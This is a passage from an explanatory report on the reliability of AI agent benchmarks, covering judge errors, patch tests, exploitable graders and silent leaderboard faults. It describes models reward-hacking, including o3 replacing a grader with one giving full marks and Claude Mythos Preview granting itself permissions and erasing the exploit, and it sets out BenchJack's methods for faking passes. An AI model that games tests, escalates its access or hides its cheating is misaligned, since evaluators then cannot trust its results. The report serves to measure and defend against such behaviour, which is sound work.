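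*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models in customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured error rate to correct the reported score. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (reported score − f) / (1 − r − f)

Both f and r have to be measured on the agent under test. In the example above, correcting the 50.7% with the 4.7% rate measured on the other agent would give about 48%, when the true figure is 40%. So a team that checks its judge against human verdicts once and then upgrades its agent can't rely on the old correction.

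Giving the judge more information does not necessarily help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers runs in which the agent claims success but the environment shows otherwise. The researchers tested how well five judge models, under many different prompts, separated these false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. They scored each judge by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No set-up exceeded 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification, which was more than the agent itself had seen, changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632.

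Results were worse on AppWorld, where agents operate apps through APIs. The judges tended to treat a long series of API calls as proof of completion, even if none had changed anything. GPT-4o reached only 0.537 with a checklist in its prompt that warned about this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.368, worse than guessing, and fell to 0.274 with the checklist. A separate detector reached 0.953 on the same data, so the transcripts contained evidence that the judges missed.

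*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the errors of judges that grade phone tasks from screenshots. Judges often accept a failure because the last screen looks right, because the agent did part of the task, or because they overlook a condition such as "cheapest". They reject successes when they rely too much on the last screenshot and miss earlier evidence, or when the agent changed something that no screenshot shows. For these hidden changes, checking the app's data would work better than any judge.

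Some evaluators limit what the judge decides. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) have models label individual pieces of evidence, require a majority of three votes, and use fixed rules to reach the verdict. The 89.3% agreement in *Beyond Task Completion* suggests that judges can handle specific questions, although the AppWorld checklist helped GPT-4o little and Claude not at all. Voting helps only when the judge's errors vary between readings, so it won't correct a judge that misreads a long series of calls the same way each time.

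### What stricter tests cost

Adding tests to a grader can remove false passes, but it can also create false fails, because each new test can only reduce the set of solutions the grader accepts. For the same reason, a new test can't fix an existing false fail. A test is fair if it checks only what the task requires. The seaborn agent's task was to handle missing data in either input, so a test with data missing only from x is fair. A test that requires a function called `get_annotation` is unfair because nothing in the task calls for that name.

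Security patching benchmarks illustrate this trade-off. Many give the agent a bug that crashes a program, then check whether the input that caused the crash still crashes it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) added a stricter check. For 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects, it ran each patch against the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix.

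| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' older tests barely separated good patches from bad ones, as all three models passed them about 95% of the time or more.

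A bug in the programming language PHP shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of numbers or letters, crashed on certain mixtures of input types. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition, while an AI-generated patch raised an error whenever either input was not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but the AI patch also blocks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to support.

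From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the rate of stopping the crash rose by 12.5 points and the rate of passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points. The gap between the two rates is still large, but it has narrowed. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that success on the maintainers' tests is improving much more slowly than symptom suppression.

The weaker check was also more sensitive to hints. In the Go projects, showing Sonnet 4.0 the code that triggered the crash raised the rate at which it stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%, but raised its pass rate on the maintainers' tests only from 41.9% to 48.4%. A benchmark that checks only for the crash could show a big improvement from a change in the prompt alone.

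Other studies find a similar gap. *PatchBench* (2026) covers 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks under the full set of checks. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), Yu, Shi and colleagues, who include two of the Northwestern researchers, tested three repair systems on 209 bugs. More than 40% of the patches that had passed the basic tests failed the maintainers' new ones. Of the patches that also passed the new tests, more than 70% did the same thing as the maintainers' own fixes.

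But the maintainers' tests are the kind that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench. Maintainers write them for their own fix, so they may require an error message or design choice that another good fix would not share. Some of the patches that fail these tests are as wrong as the PHP one, and others may be acceptable. Opus 4.7 therefore probably fixed between 60.7% and 90.2% of the bugs properly.

A stricter check also adds ways for the harness to fail. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and updated the project's tests to cover it. The maintainers' new test changed the same file, so the harness couldn't add it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts can affect up to about 32% of the bugs in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' version.

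Over-strict tests can affect which differences between models are statistically significant. *CVE-Bench*, a smaller benchmark from one developer, measures how well agents patch known vulnerabilities and passes a patch only if it satisfies every hidden security test. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name tests attacks.) In May 2026 the developer found that five of the tests rejected valid fixes. According to the correction, repairing them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 points and left the ranking unchanged, but some differences between model families became statistically significant.

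## Checks that an agent can satisfy without doing the task

An agent that can't do any of a benchmark's tasks can sometimes get a perfect score by interfering with the grading. This happens when the grader relies on something the agent can change or read.

SWE-bench Verified has this weakness. Its harness runs the tests in the same container as the agent's code, then uses the test run's printed output to determine which tests passed. The agent's code can therefore change that output to list every test as passed, and the grader has no way to distinguish the altered output from a real result.

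### Eight kinds of flaw

At the University of California, Berkeley, Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, which they also turned into a 30-question checklist for benchmark authors:

- No isolation: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter what the grader runs or reads.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution, for example in a repository's history or on a public website.
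- Running the agent's output as code: the grader executes text that the agent wrote, which can let the agent change the grader itself.
- Unprotected judge prompts: the harness pastes the agent's answer into a judge model's prompt without marking it off, so the answer can include instructions to the judge.
- Weak text matching: the grader accepts a reply that has the right words somewhere among wrong ones.
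- Gaps in the scoring logic: some route through the grading code skips a check, or doesn't count an error as a failure.
- Trusting unverified results: the grader accepts test reports, logs or score files that the agent could have written.
- Excessive permissions: the agent has administrator rights, network access or files that the task doesn't require.

The last flaw rarely breaks a benchmark on its own, but it makes the others worse. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, has a grader that runs the agent's text as code, which alone can produce false passes. The program that runs this code also has administrator rights and control over the host's containers, so an agent could take over the machine that runs the evaluation.

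### One flaw, almost every task

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to test benchmarks for these flaws. The program directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) to attack a benchmark. The coding agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the points where a tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then looks for each of the eight flaws and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it, and keeps improving it to pass as many tasks as possible without doing them.

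The attack has to go through the benchmark's official launch procedure and can't modify the benchmark beforehand. It is also supposed to use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during a test.

In the May 2026 paper, the attacks passed nearly every task on nine of ten benchmarks. The lowest pass rate among those nine was on SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, where the attack passed 79 of 88. The remaining nine SkillsBench tasks failed because of container errors, so they may be just as vulnerable to the attack.

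The group had published earlier results on eight benchmarks in an April blog post. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported scores of 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld. In the May paper, the OSWorld attack passed all 369 tasks. A benchmark that partly resists one attack may therefore still fail completely against a better one.

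The audit found 219 separate flaws, but that total is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. An attacker can get a perfect score from just one benchmark-wide flaw in some cases, but gains little from even dozens of single-task flaws. Missing isolation and trust in unverified results were the two flaws that most often made the successful attacks possible, although missing isolation accounted for relatively few of the 219.

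An attack affects only the tasks that use the component it targets. In AgentBench, the flawed grader handles only the database tasks, so the attack passed all 300 of those and none of the other 603. In NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, one of the three parts contains 5,000 of the 5,030 tasks, so an attack on that part's grader passed 99.4% of the benchmark.

A task-by-task audit can therefore miss a flaw in the shared grading code that lets an agent pass every task, even if reviewers read every task description and confirm every reference solution.

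### What repairs could not fix

Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent to patch the flaws in each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the patched version. Almost all the original attacks stopped working after one round, but on most benchmarks BenchJack found new ones that worked nearly as well.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks passed by the first attack | Tasks passed by a new attack after one round of repairs |
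|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Errands on websites | 100% | 6.4% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 100% | 7.9% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to software projects | 100% | 23.4% |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 100% | 80.0% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 94.6% |
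| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding tasks | 100% | 100% |

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had improved most. After three rounds of repairs, attacks passed under 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether a separate process, user account or container produces the data that the grader reads. Terminal-Bench doesn't have this separation. Its patch added a protected channel for test results, but the agent had administrator rights and could replace a program that the tests relied on. The false result then came through the protected channel. A lasting repair would require redesigning the harness to run the tests in a fresh container.

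The two SWE-bench variants show how much it can help to separate grading from the agent's container. The patched SWE-Bench Pro interprets test logs outside the container and ignores any results file written inside it. The remaining attacks worked only on some of the benchmark's Python projects. SWE-bench Verified instead got a list of forbidden files, and BenchJack found a route that the list didn't cover.

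A patch removed MLE-bench's private answers from the agent's container, but the tasks come from public Kaggle competitions, so an agent with network access could still recover the answers from the original data. Fixing this would require test data that nobody can match to the public files.

The 0% figures for WebArena and OSWorld mean only that one auditor, running on one coding agent, found no further attack. Some of the repairs would also block honest agents. In one group of OSWorld tasks, the correct response is to declare the task impossible. The original grader passed any agent that did so, and the first repair required at least three other actions beforehand. BenchJack got past this with three idle actions, while an honest agent that immediately recognized the task as impossible would fail. Another OSWorld patch gives a score of 0 on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine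 the agent controls, so no agent can pass those tasks.

### How often agents do it

These percentages measure how far an attacker could exploit the checks, not how many published passes are false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these attacks in normal evaluations. To find out how often models do, evaluators have to look at transcripts of real runs.

Hamin and Edelman did this in 2025 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and unrelated to CAIS. They used an AI tool to search the centre's past transcripts for cheating, and divided what they found into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring. They report the share of transcripts in which cheating led to a pass:

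- Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises): at least 0.3%, from searching the web for flags and walkthroughs.
- SWE-bench Verified: at least 0.1% from looking up newer versions of the code, and at least 0.2% from disabling checks so that the tests passed.
- CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench: at least 4.8%, from crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

An attack could pass all 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI found grader gaming in only about one transcript in 500. The true rate may be higher, since CAISI's figure is a lower bound. The transcripts also predate the models of 2026, and Jain's study of SWE-Bench Pro found that a newer model can get most of its passes by looking up fixes.

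The rate of reward hacking also varies a lot between tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had a reward hacking rate of 0.7% on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, METR counted 39 reward hacks in 128 runs, or 30.4%. All 39 came from three tasks, and o3 reward hacked in all 21 runs of one of them. METR's explanations for the gap include that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, that the RE-Bench tasks were harder, and that the scaffolds differed.

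In this work, o3 hacked or tried to hack in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs. The failed attempts include runs in which the agent looked for answers that weren't there. Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs, but the figure covers only o3 on RE-Bench.

More recent tests have found higher rates, although some of these tests were designed to tempt the agent. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of runs judged to be reward hacking, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. The share was above half for five of the seven agents. Kimi's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 runs produced no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

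The scaffold may also affect how often an agent reward-hacks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold to get better grades. On a subset of KernelBench, the reward-hacking rate was 55% for the original version and 39% and 32% for two later versions. The rewriting process had not selected for lower rates, and the experiment doesn't identify which changes caused the drop.

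The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

These rates can't be combined into a general cheating rate, because the evaluators count different things. CAISI's figures cover only successful cheating, while METR's o3 figures include attempts. AISI's definition covers actions outside a task's scope or against its rules, but under CAISI's, an agent can cheat without breaking any stated rule. According to NIST's account of the work, the important question for measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

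### Are the attacks artificial?

BenchJack's attacks may be weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary evaluations. Its coding agent had the benchmark's source code and instructions to break it, whereas an agent under test usually has only the task. Wang and colleagues accept that real models might find some of the attacks hard to devise.

Some of the attacks also seem to go beyond the study's own rules. In the WebArena attack, the program that stood in for the agent's model also answered the calls to the judge model and marked the answers correct. A real agent can't normally do that, so the 100% for WebArena is best read as an upper limit. BenchJack's instructions also forbid the tested agent from downloading files to cheat, but the MLE-bench attack relies on downloading the original competition data.

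Developers and evaluators already check for cheating. METR removes successful reward hacks from its reported results when it detects them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used a judge model to help audit all 1,300 of its runs. Each run got a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of about 0.3 means that the agent took a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or more means that the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass of the grader.

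But models have also come up with similar attacks unprompted. In METR's tests, o3 copied a correct result that the scoring code had already computed, and on another task it replaced the grader with one that always gave full marks. Both attacks were possible because the grading code wasn't isolated from the model. Buntz also mentions a case documented by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, unable to solve a task directly, wrote an exploit that gave the model extra permissions and then erased itself.

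Access to the scoring code probably matters, since o3's rate of reward hacking was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, where it could see that code, than on HCAST. Withholding the code from the agent gives less protection when the grader is public. Many of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study publish their grading code, and an agent with web access may be able to read it.

Methods for detecting cheating also miss cases. METR compared two ways of finding reward hacks on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI monitor found four and a search for unusually high scores found three, but only two of the hacks were found by both. CAISI points out that spot checks are even less reliable when cheating is rare. AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

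Warnings in the prompt don't reliably prevent cheating either. METR added various instructions to the RE-Bench task that o3 had hacked in every run. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect; it still planned a hack in most attempts. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts. It seemed able to recognize that the user did not want this. METR asked it ten times whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

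METR also warns against training models to avoid whatever a monitor detects, because they may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then fixing them. BenchJack's results support this approach for benchmarks with good isolation, but the others need design changes first.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

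METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on what METR did with the runs in which it had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
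| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these ways of handling cheating runs measures ability accurately. Counting every such run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Coding agents on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, often looked up fixes that they could have worked out. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with passes known to be false. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

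The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of more than 270 hours would presumably put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. NIST points out that loopholes disadvantage models that respect the intent of the instructions. METR's usual method removes that disadvantage when METR catches the cheating, but can then underrate the model that cheated.

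METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

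## Errors in running the grader and storing its results

A benchmark with solvable tasks and a sound grading rule can still produce wrong scores. The harness may misapply the rule, log the agent's actions incorrectly or add up the cost wrongly, and if it gives no error message, the resulting number usually looks believable. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes four such faults in two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard.

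Liu, a researcher at Shandong University, downloaded the published records, recomputed scores and costs from the most detailed logs, and compared the results with the leaderboards, without running any agents or calling any models. The figures count episodes (single attempts at one task) and runs (passes through a whole benchmark).

### The Generalist's missing grades

HAL tested the same models on the airline part of τ-bench in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own Generalist, which is meant for many kinds of task. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, o4-mini at high reasoning effort scores 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist.

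Liu compared the scaffolds on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds, the Generalist trailed by 13 points, and it scored lower with eight of the nine. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent performs much worse on a specialised job.

The gap came from how the Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench grades an episode only if the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist runs its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't answer with the stop signal, so the grader never checks the database and HAL stores a reward of 0.

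As a result, the grader ran when the Generalist handed the customer to a human, but often did not run when the Generalist dealt with the request itself. The grader ran in 51% of the Generalist's episodes and 98% of Tool-Calling's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below the limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agents' actions in the version of τ-bench that HAL's set-up specifies and applying the benchmark's reward function. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. (Both figures include Claude Opus 4, which has no Tool-Calling run.) Tool-Calling's accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points for any model, because the grader had already scored nearly all of its episodes. On the nine models run with both agents, the 13-point gap between the Generalist and Tool-Calling became a tie.

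| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

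The tie is an average, and the results vary considerably by model. After re-grading, the Generalist is about 10 points ahead for two models, 7 to 11 points behind for two others, and within 3 points for the remaining five. Re-grading reverses the order only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine.

These per-model figures are rough because each Generalist score rests on 40 to 82 episodes. With 40 episodes, a single pass is worth 2.5 points. If the episodes are independent, a score of 0.38 from 40 of them has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so even o3's remaining gap could be chance. Liu relies on the direction of the change. Grading every episode raised the Generalist's score for every model, and it reversed 48 of the 351 possible pairwise orderings among the 27 separate runs of the two scaffolds.

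### Solved tasks and untouched databases

Some of the recovered passes are better evidence of ability than others. Liu's per-model rates imply that re-grading turned about 77 of the Generalist's 613 episodes from failures into passes. In 23 of these, the task required a change to the database, and the agent's tool calls include that change every time. HAL had recorded a zero for each of them, so these are clear false fails. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

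The other 54 or so, about 70% of the gain, come from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes an agent on these if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. Tool-Calling got its passes under the same rule, so the re-grade treats the two scaffolds alike. But the rise to 0.43 is only partly a sign of unrecognised skill, since the Generalist would have reached about 0.34 with only the 23 solved tasks added.

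Liu does not report Tool-Calling's accuracy on the tasks that require a change, so part of the original gap may remain on those tasks. Ending early may also have helped the Generalist on the read-only tasks. In these tasks, the customer often wants something the policy forbids, and an agent that exits after one closing message has fewer chances to give in. The replay can't test this because it runs without the simulated customer.

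Other checks support the re-grade. When Liu ran the grader again at the recorded end of each of 1,951 graded episodes, it gave the recorded reward every time. Replaying only the agent's own actions gave the recorded reward less often, in 97% of Tool-Calling's graded episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were recorded passes that the replay graded as failures, so the replay probably recovers too few passes.

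The tie doesn't prove that the two scaffolds are equally well designed. They have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the system prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. HAL's newer page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and points readers to a subset of the other 26. The re-grade recovers the score that the benchmark should have reported, but it doesn't correct for errors in the tasks.

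### Costs counted twice

HAL lists a cost next to each score so that users can weigh accuracy against price, but in many rows the listed cost is double the real one. HAL logs model calls with Weave, a tracing library that records each operation as a span. A single request can produce two spans, an outer one for the wrapper code that made the request and an inner one for the provider's client library. Both contain the same response and usage figures. HAL's code added up all the spans, so it counted the cost of such a request twice.

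In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported usage was exactly double the total for the outermost spans, and in 46 it was correct. Across the 133 runs with usable data, the reported cost was 36.5% too high. Liu could match 94 leaderboard rows to a logged archive, and 44 of them had a doubled cost in the archive's own results.

HAL doubled only some costs, which makes its cost comparisons between agents unreliable. Whether a cost was doubled depends on how the run's requests reached the provider, which varies with the scaffold and the model. For Claude Opus 4.1 on the airline tasks, HAL lists $149.98 for Tool-Calling at high reasoning effort, but the outermost spans add up to $74.99. The *TAU-bench Airline* page also lists $69.78 for the same model and scaffold without high reasoning. If HAL doubled that figure too, the extra reasoning roughly doubled the cost, but if it didn't, the extra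 reasoning added only about $5. All of these costs are plausible for fifty airline tasks, and readers can't tell from the page which are right.

Large cost differences remain even after correcting for the error. On SciCode, in which agents write code for scientific research problems, all ten runs of the simplest scaffold have correct costs, while most runs of the other two are listed at about twice their real cost. HAL's *SciCode* page lists o4-mini in the simple scaffold at $1.74 and o3 in a tool-calling scaffold at $111.11, with both scoring 9.23%. Even at half its listed cost, o3 would be about 32 times as expensive. The error matters most when two agents' costs are within a factor of two of each other, because it can reverse which one appears cheaper.

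Makers of tracing tools know about this problem. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* warns that totals will be too high if an outer span repeats the usage of the spans inside it, and Braintrust, a similar tool, tells users to leave wrapper spans out of their cost queries. The HAL team (Kapoor and colleagues) removed the redundant Weave entries when preparing transcripts for its own analysis, but the code behind the cost column kept them.

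### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench produces the correct final database by resetting the data and running the reference solution's actions through the same function that ran the agent's actions. That function also adds each action to a list, which HAL saves as the agent's actions. A stored record can therefore show the agent's actions followed by the reference solution's.

Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the raw model output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. These include records from a third scaffold, Few-Shot, whose results HAL had withdrawn because the scaffold's examples came from the test. In 58 records the agent made no tool call, but the list contains the complete reference solution.

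This fault doesn't change the published scores, because the grader has already recorded the agent's final database before it replays the reference solution. It does affect later uses of the records. A researcher who counts actions to measure efficiency will count some of the grader's, and a developer who trains a model on the records may train it on the benchmark's answers. The extra actions also make re-grading less reliable. Among records whose reference solution has at least two actions (not counting those that end the episode), replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded reward 70% of the time, and 92% once the grader's actions were removed.

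Cutting off the end of each list doesn't fully fix the problem, because the grader's actions usually, but not always, come last. When the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, the grader runs immediately and the harness adds the closing message afterwards, which leaves the reference solution in the middle of the list.

Liu's first audit, posted in September 2026, missed this. It counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions appeared at the end of the list, so it counted 73 Generalist episodes as ungraded even though the grader had run. Liu published corrections in early November, and the 51% and 98% figures come from the corrected method.

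### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

Maintainers often improve a grader after publishing scores, and τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved transcripts with the newer code. Liu installed four versions of the software and varied the grading code and the task data separately to see which of them changed the scores. As a check, Liu re-graded Claude Opus 4.5's banking file under release 1.0.1 and got a pass rate of 24.74%, the same as the official figure.

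The maintainers handled the banking tasks well by announcing that banking scores from before and after release 1.0.1 were not comparable and publishing tables of the old and new results. They expected their grading fixes to only raise scores, apart from one corrected answer that could cause a task to fail. In the transcripts that Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure, and all of the score changes came from the grading code. Four of the 136 pairwise orderings among the leaderboard's 17 submissions still reversed, and Gemini 3 Flash went from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The model itself had not changed, so its old place reflected errors in the earlier grader.

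The airline tasks are a less clear case. Release 1.0.0 of the benchmark from Barres and colleagues, also known as τ³-bench, included more than 75 task fixes across the existing domains. By Liu's count, it substantively changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes list the fixes but include no warning that old and new scores are no longer comparable. Re-grading four older result files under the new criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 episodes, in both directions. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

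If the fixes are right, the new scores are more accurate than the old ones. But if someone compares a re-graded file with one that still has its original grades, a 7-point difference between two models could come entirely from the change in criteria.

In telecom, the re-grade itself was wrong. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that τ²-bench has an interactive mode, in which the agent guides a simulated customer who has separate tools for the phone, and a solo mode, in which the agent performs all the actions itself. The re-grading command has to rebuild the right environment for each file, and it identifies solo-mode files by checking for one particular agent name.

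Four files in the public repository came from a closely related solo agent with a different name. The command took the interactive path for these files and built an environment without the customer's tools, so every stored action that used one of those tools returned a "not found" message. Since release 1.0.1, the command has printed a warning for such a mismatch and continued, so it graded a phone that had never received the repairs. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, the largest drop being from 0.99 to 0.17. A matching file from the agent whose name the command does recognise kept its recorded score, which points to the name check as the cause.

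A drop that large is easy to notice next to the old score, but someone who re-grades a file without checking the recorded result could think 0.17 reflects a weak agent. Liu doesn't identify any published telecom ranking that used the wrong scores, so this case shows a fault in the tool, whereas the HAL errors had already reached a public leaderboard.

### Sensible parts that failed together

Each component in these cases does something reasonable. Adding up all spans is a natural way to count every model call. A grader that judges a conversation's outcome has to wait until the conversation ends. Replaying the reference solution in the real environment is the most faithful way to find the correct final state. Tolerating mismatches keeps old transcripts usable after a tool changes.

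The faults arose from how these components interacted. τ-bench's ending rule was written for a scaffold that keeps talking until the customer stops, but the HAL team connected the Generalist, which exits after its closing message. Reviewing either one alone would not have revealed a fault, because the benchmark's grader works and the Generalist finishes its work before exiting. Running the reference solution through the grader would not have exposed the fault either, because the grader works whenever it is called. The error appears only with a particular scaffold, and only in some of its episodes.

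Kapoor and colleagues designed HAL to accept any scaffold that offers a simple Python interface, so that evaluators could compare scaffolds across many benchmarks. This flexibility is HAL's main strength, but it also exposed the harness to this problem, because each new scaffold can end an episode in its own way. The team knew of the general risk. Its paper lists silent scaffold failures, which make performance look worse than it is, among the difficulties of building a shared harness.

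Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because the same conditions are common: grading that waits for a run to end, nested logs, graders that replay answers in the agent's environment, and grading code that changes while old results stay posted. This expectation is based on how the systems work, since one author examining two leaderboards over a few days can't establish how often such faults occur. HAL and τ²-bench are also unusually open. An outsider could not have done the same work on a leaderboard that publishes only its scores, so the lack of known cases elsewhere is weak evidence that other leaderboards are sound.

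By Liu's own assessment, none of the errors changes which generation of models appears stronger. They affect finer comparisons, such as those between two scaffolds, two prices or two neighbouring places in a ranking.

### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By Liu's account, a HAL maintainer replied on 7 October that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive and had added notices dated 5 October to the leaderboard. The team's reproduction makes the HAL findings much stronger than one person's reading of the logs. Liu had also recomputed the numbers with independently written code. The τ²-bench findings have less outside support, although a volunteer contributor has proposed a fix for the solo-mode check.

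The notices cover each of the three errors:

- Costs: nested spans counted the same response twice, the overstatement varies between rows, and the team has not yet recalculated the figures.
- Generalist scores: the airline results are a lower bound, and readers can't compare them directly with the Tool-Calling rows.
- Archived records: users should remove the reference actions before treating a list as the agent's own, and in some records those actions are in the middle.

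The note's term "lower bound" is accurate because HAL stored every ungraded episode as a failure, so grading those episodes could only add passes. But the note doesn't include a corrected figure. For another benchmark, *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's page lists both the automatic grader's score for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold (77.78%) and the score after manual checking (95.5%).

As of 3 November, the archives were unchanged, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and the volunteer's fix was still awaiting approval. A full correction of HAL may take some time because the team archived the harness's code repository in July and has paused adding new models to the leaderboard. The Generalist has two of the top three airline scores on HAL's home page. One of them, 56.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is tied for first place and may be too low.

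Another problem with notices on a website is that a researcher working from a copy of HAL's archive might never see them. Liu therefore suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the archive. Evaluation records circulate well beyond the sites that first publish them. For example, AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of benchmark results, offers recorded τ²-bench trials from the airline, retail and telecom domains, though there is no sign that this copy contains any of the errors.

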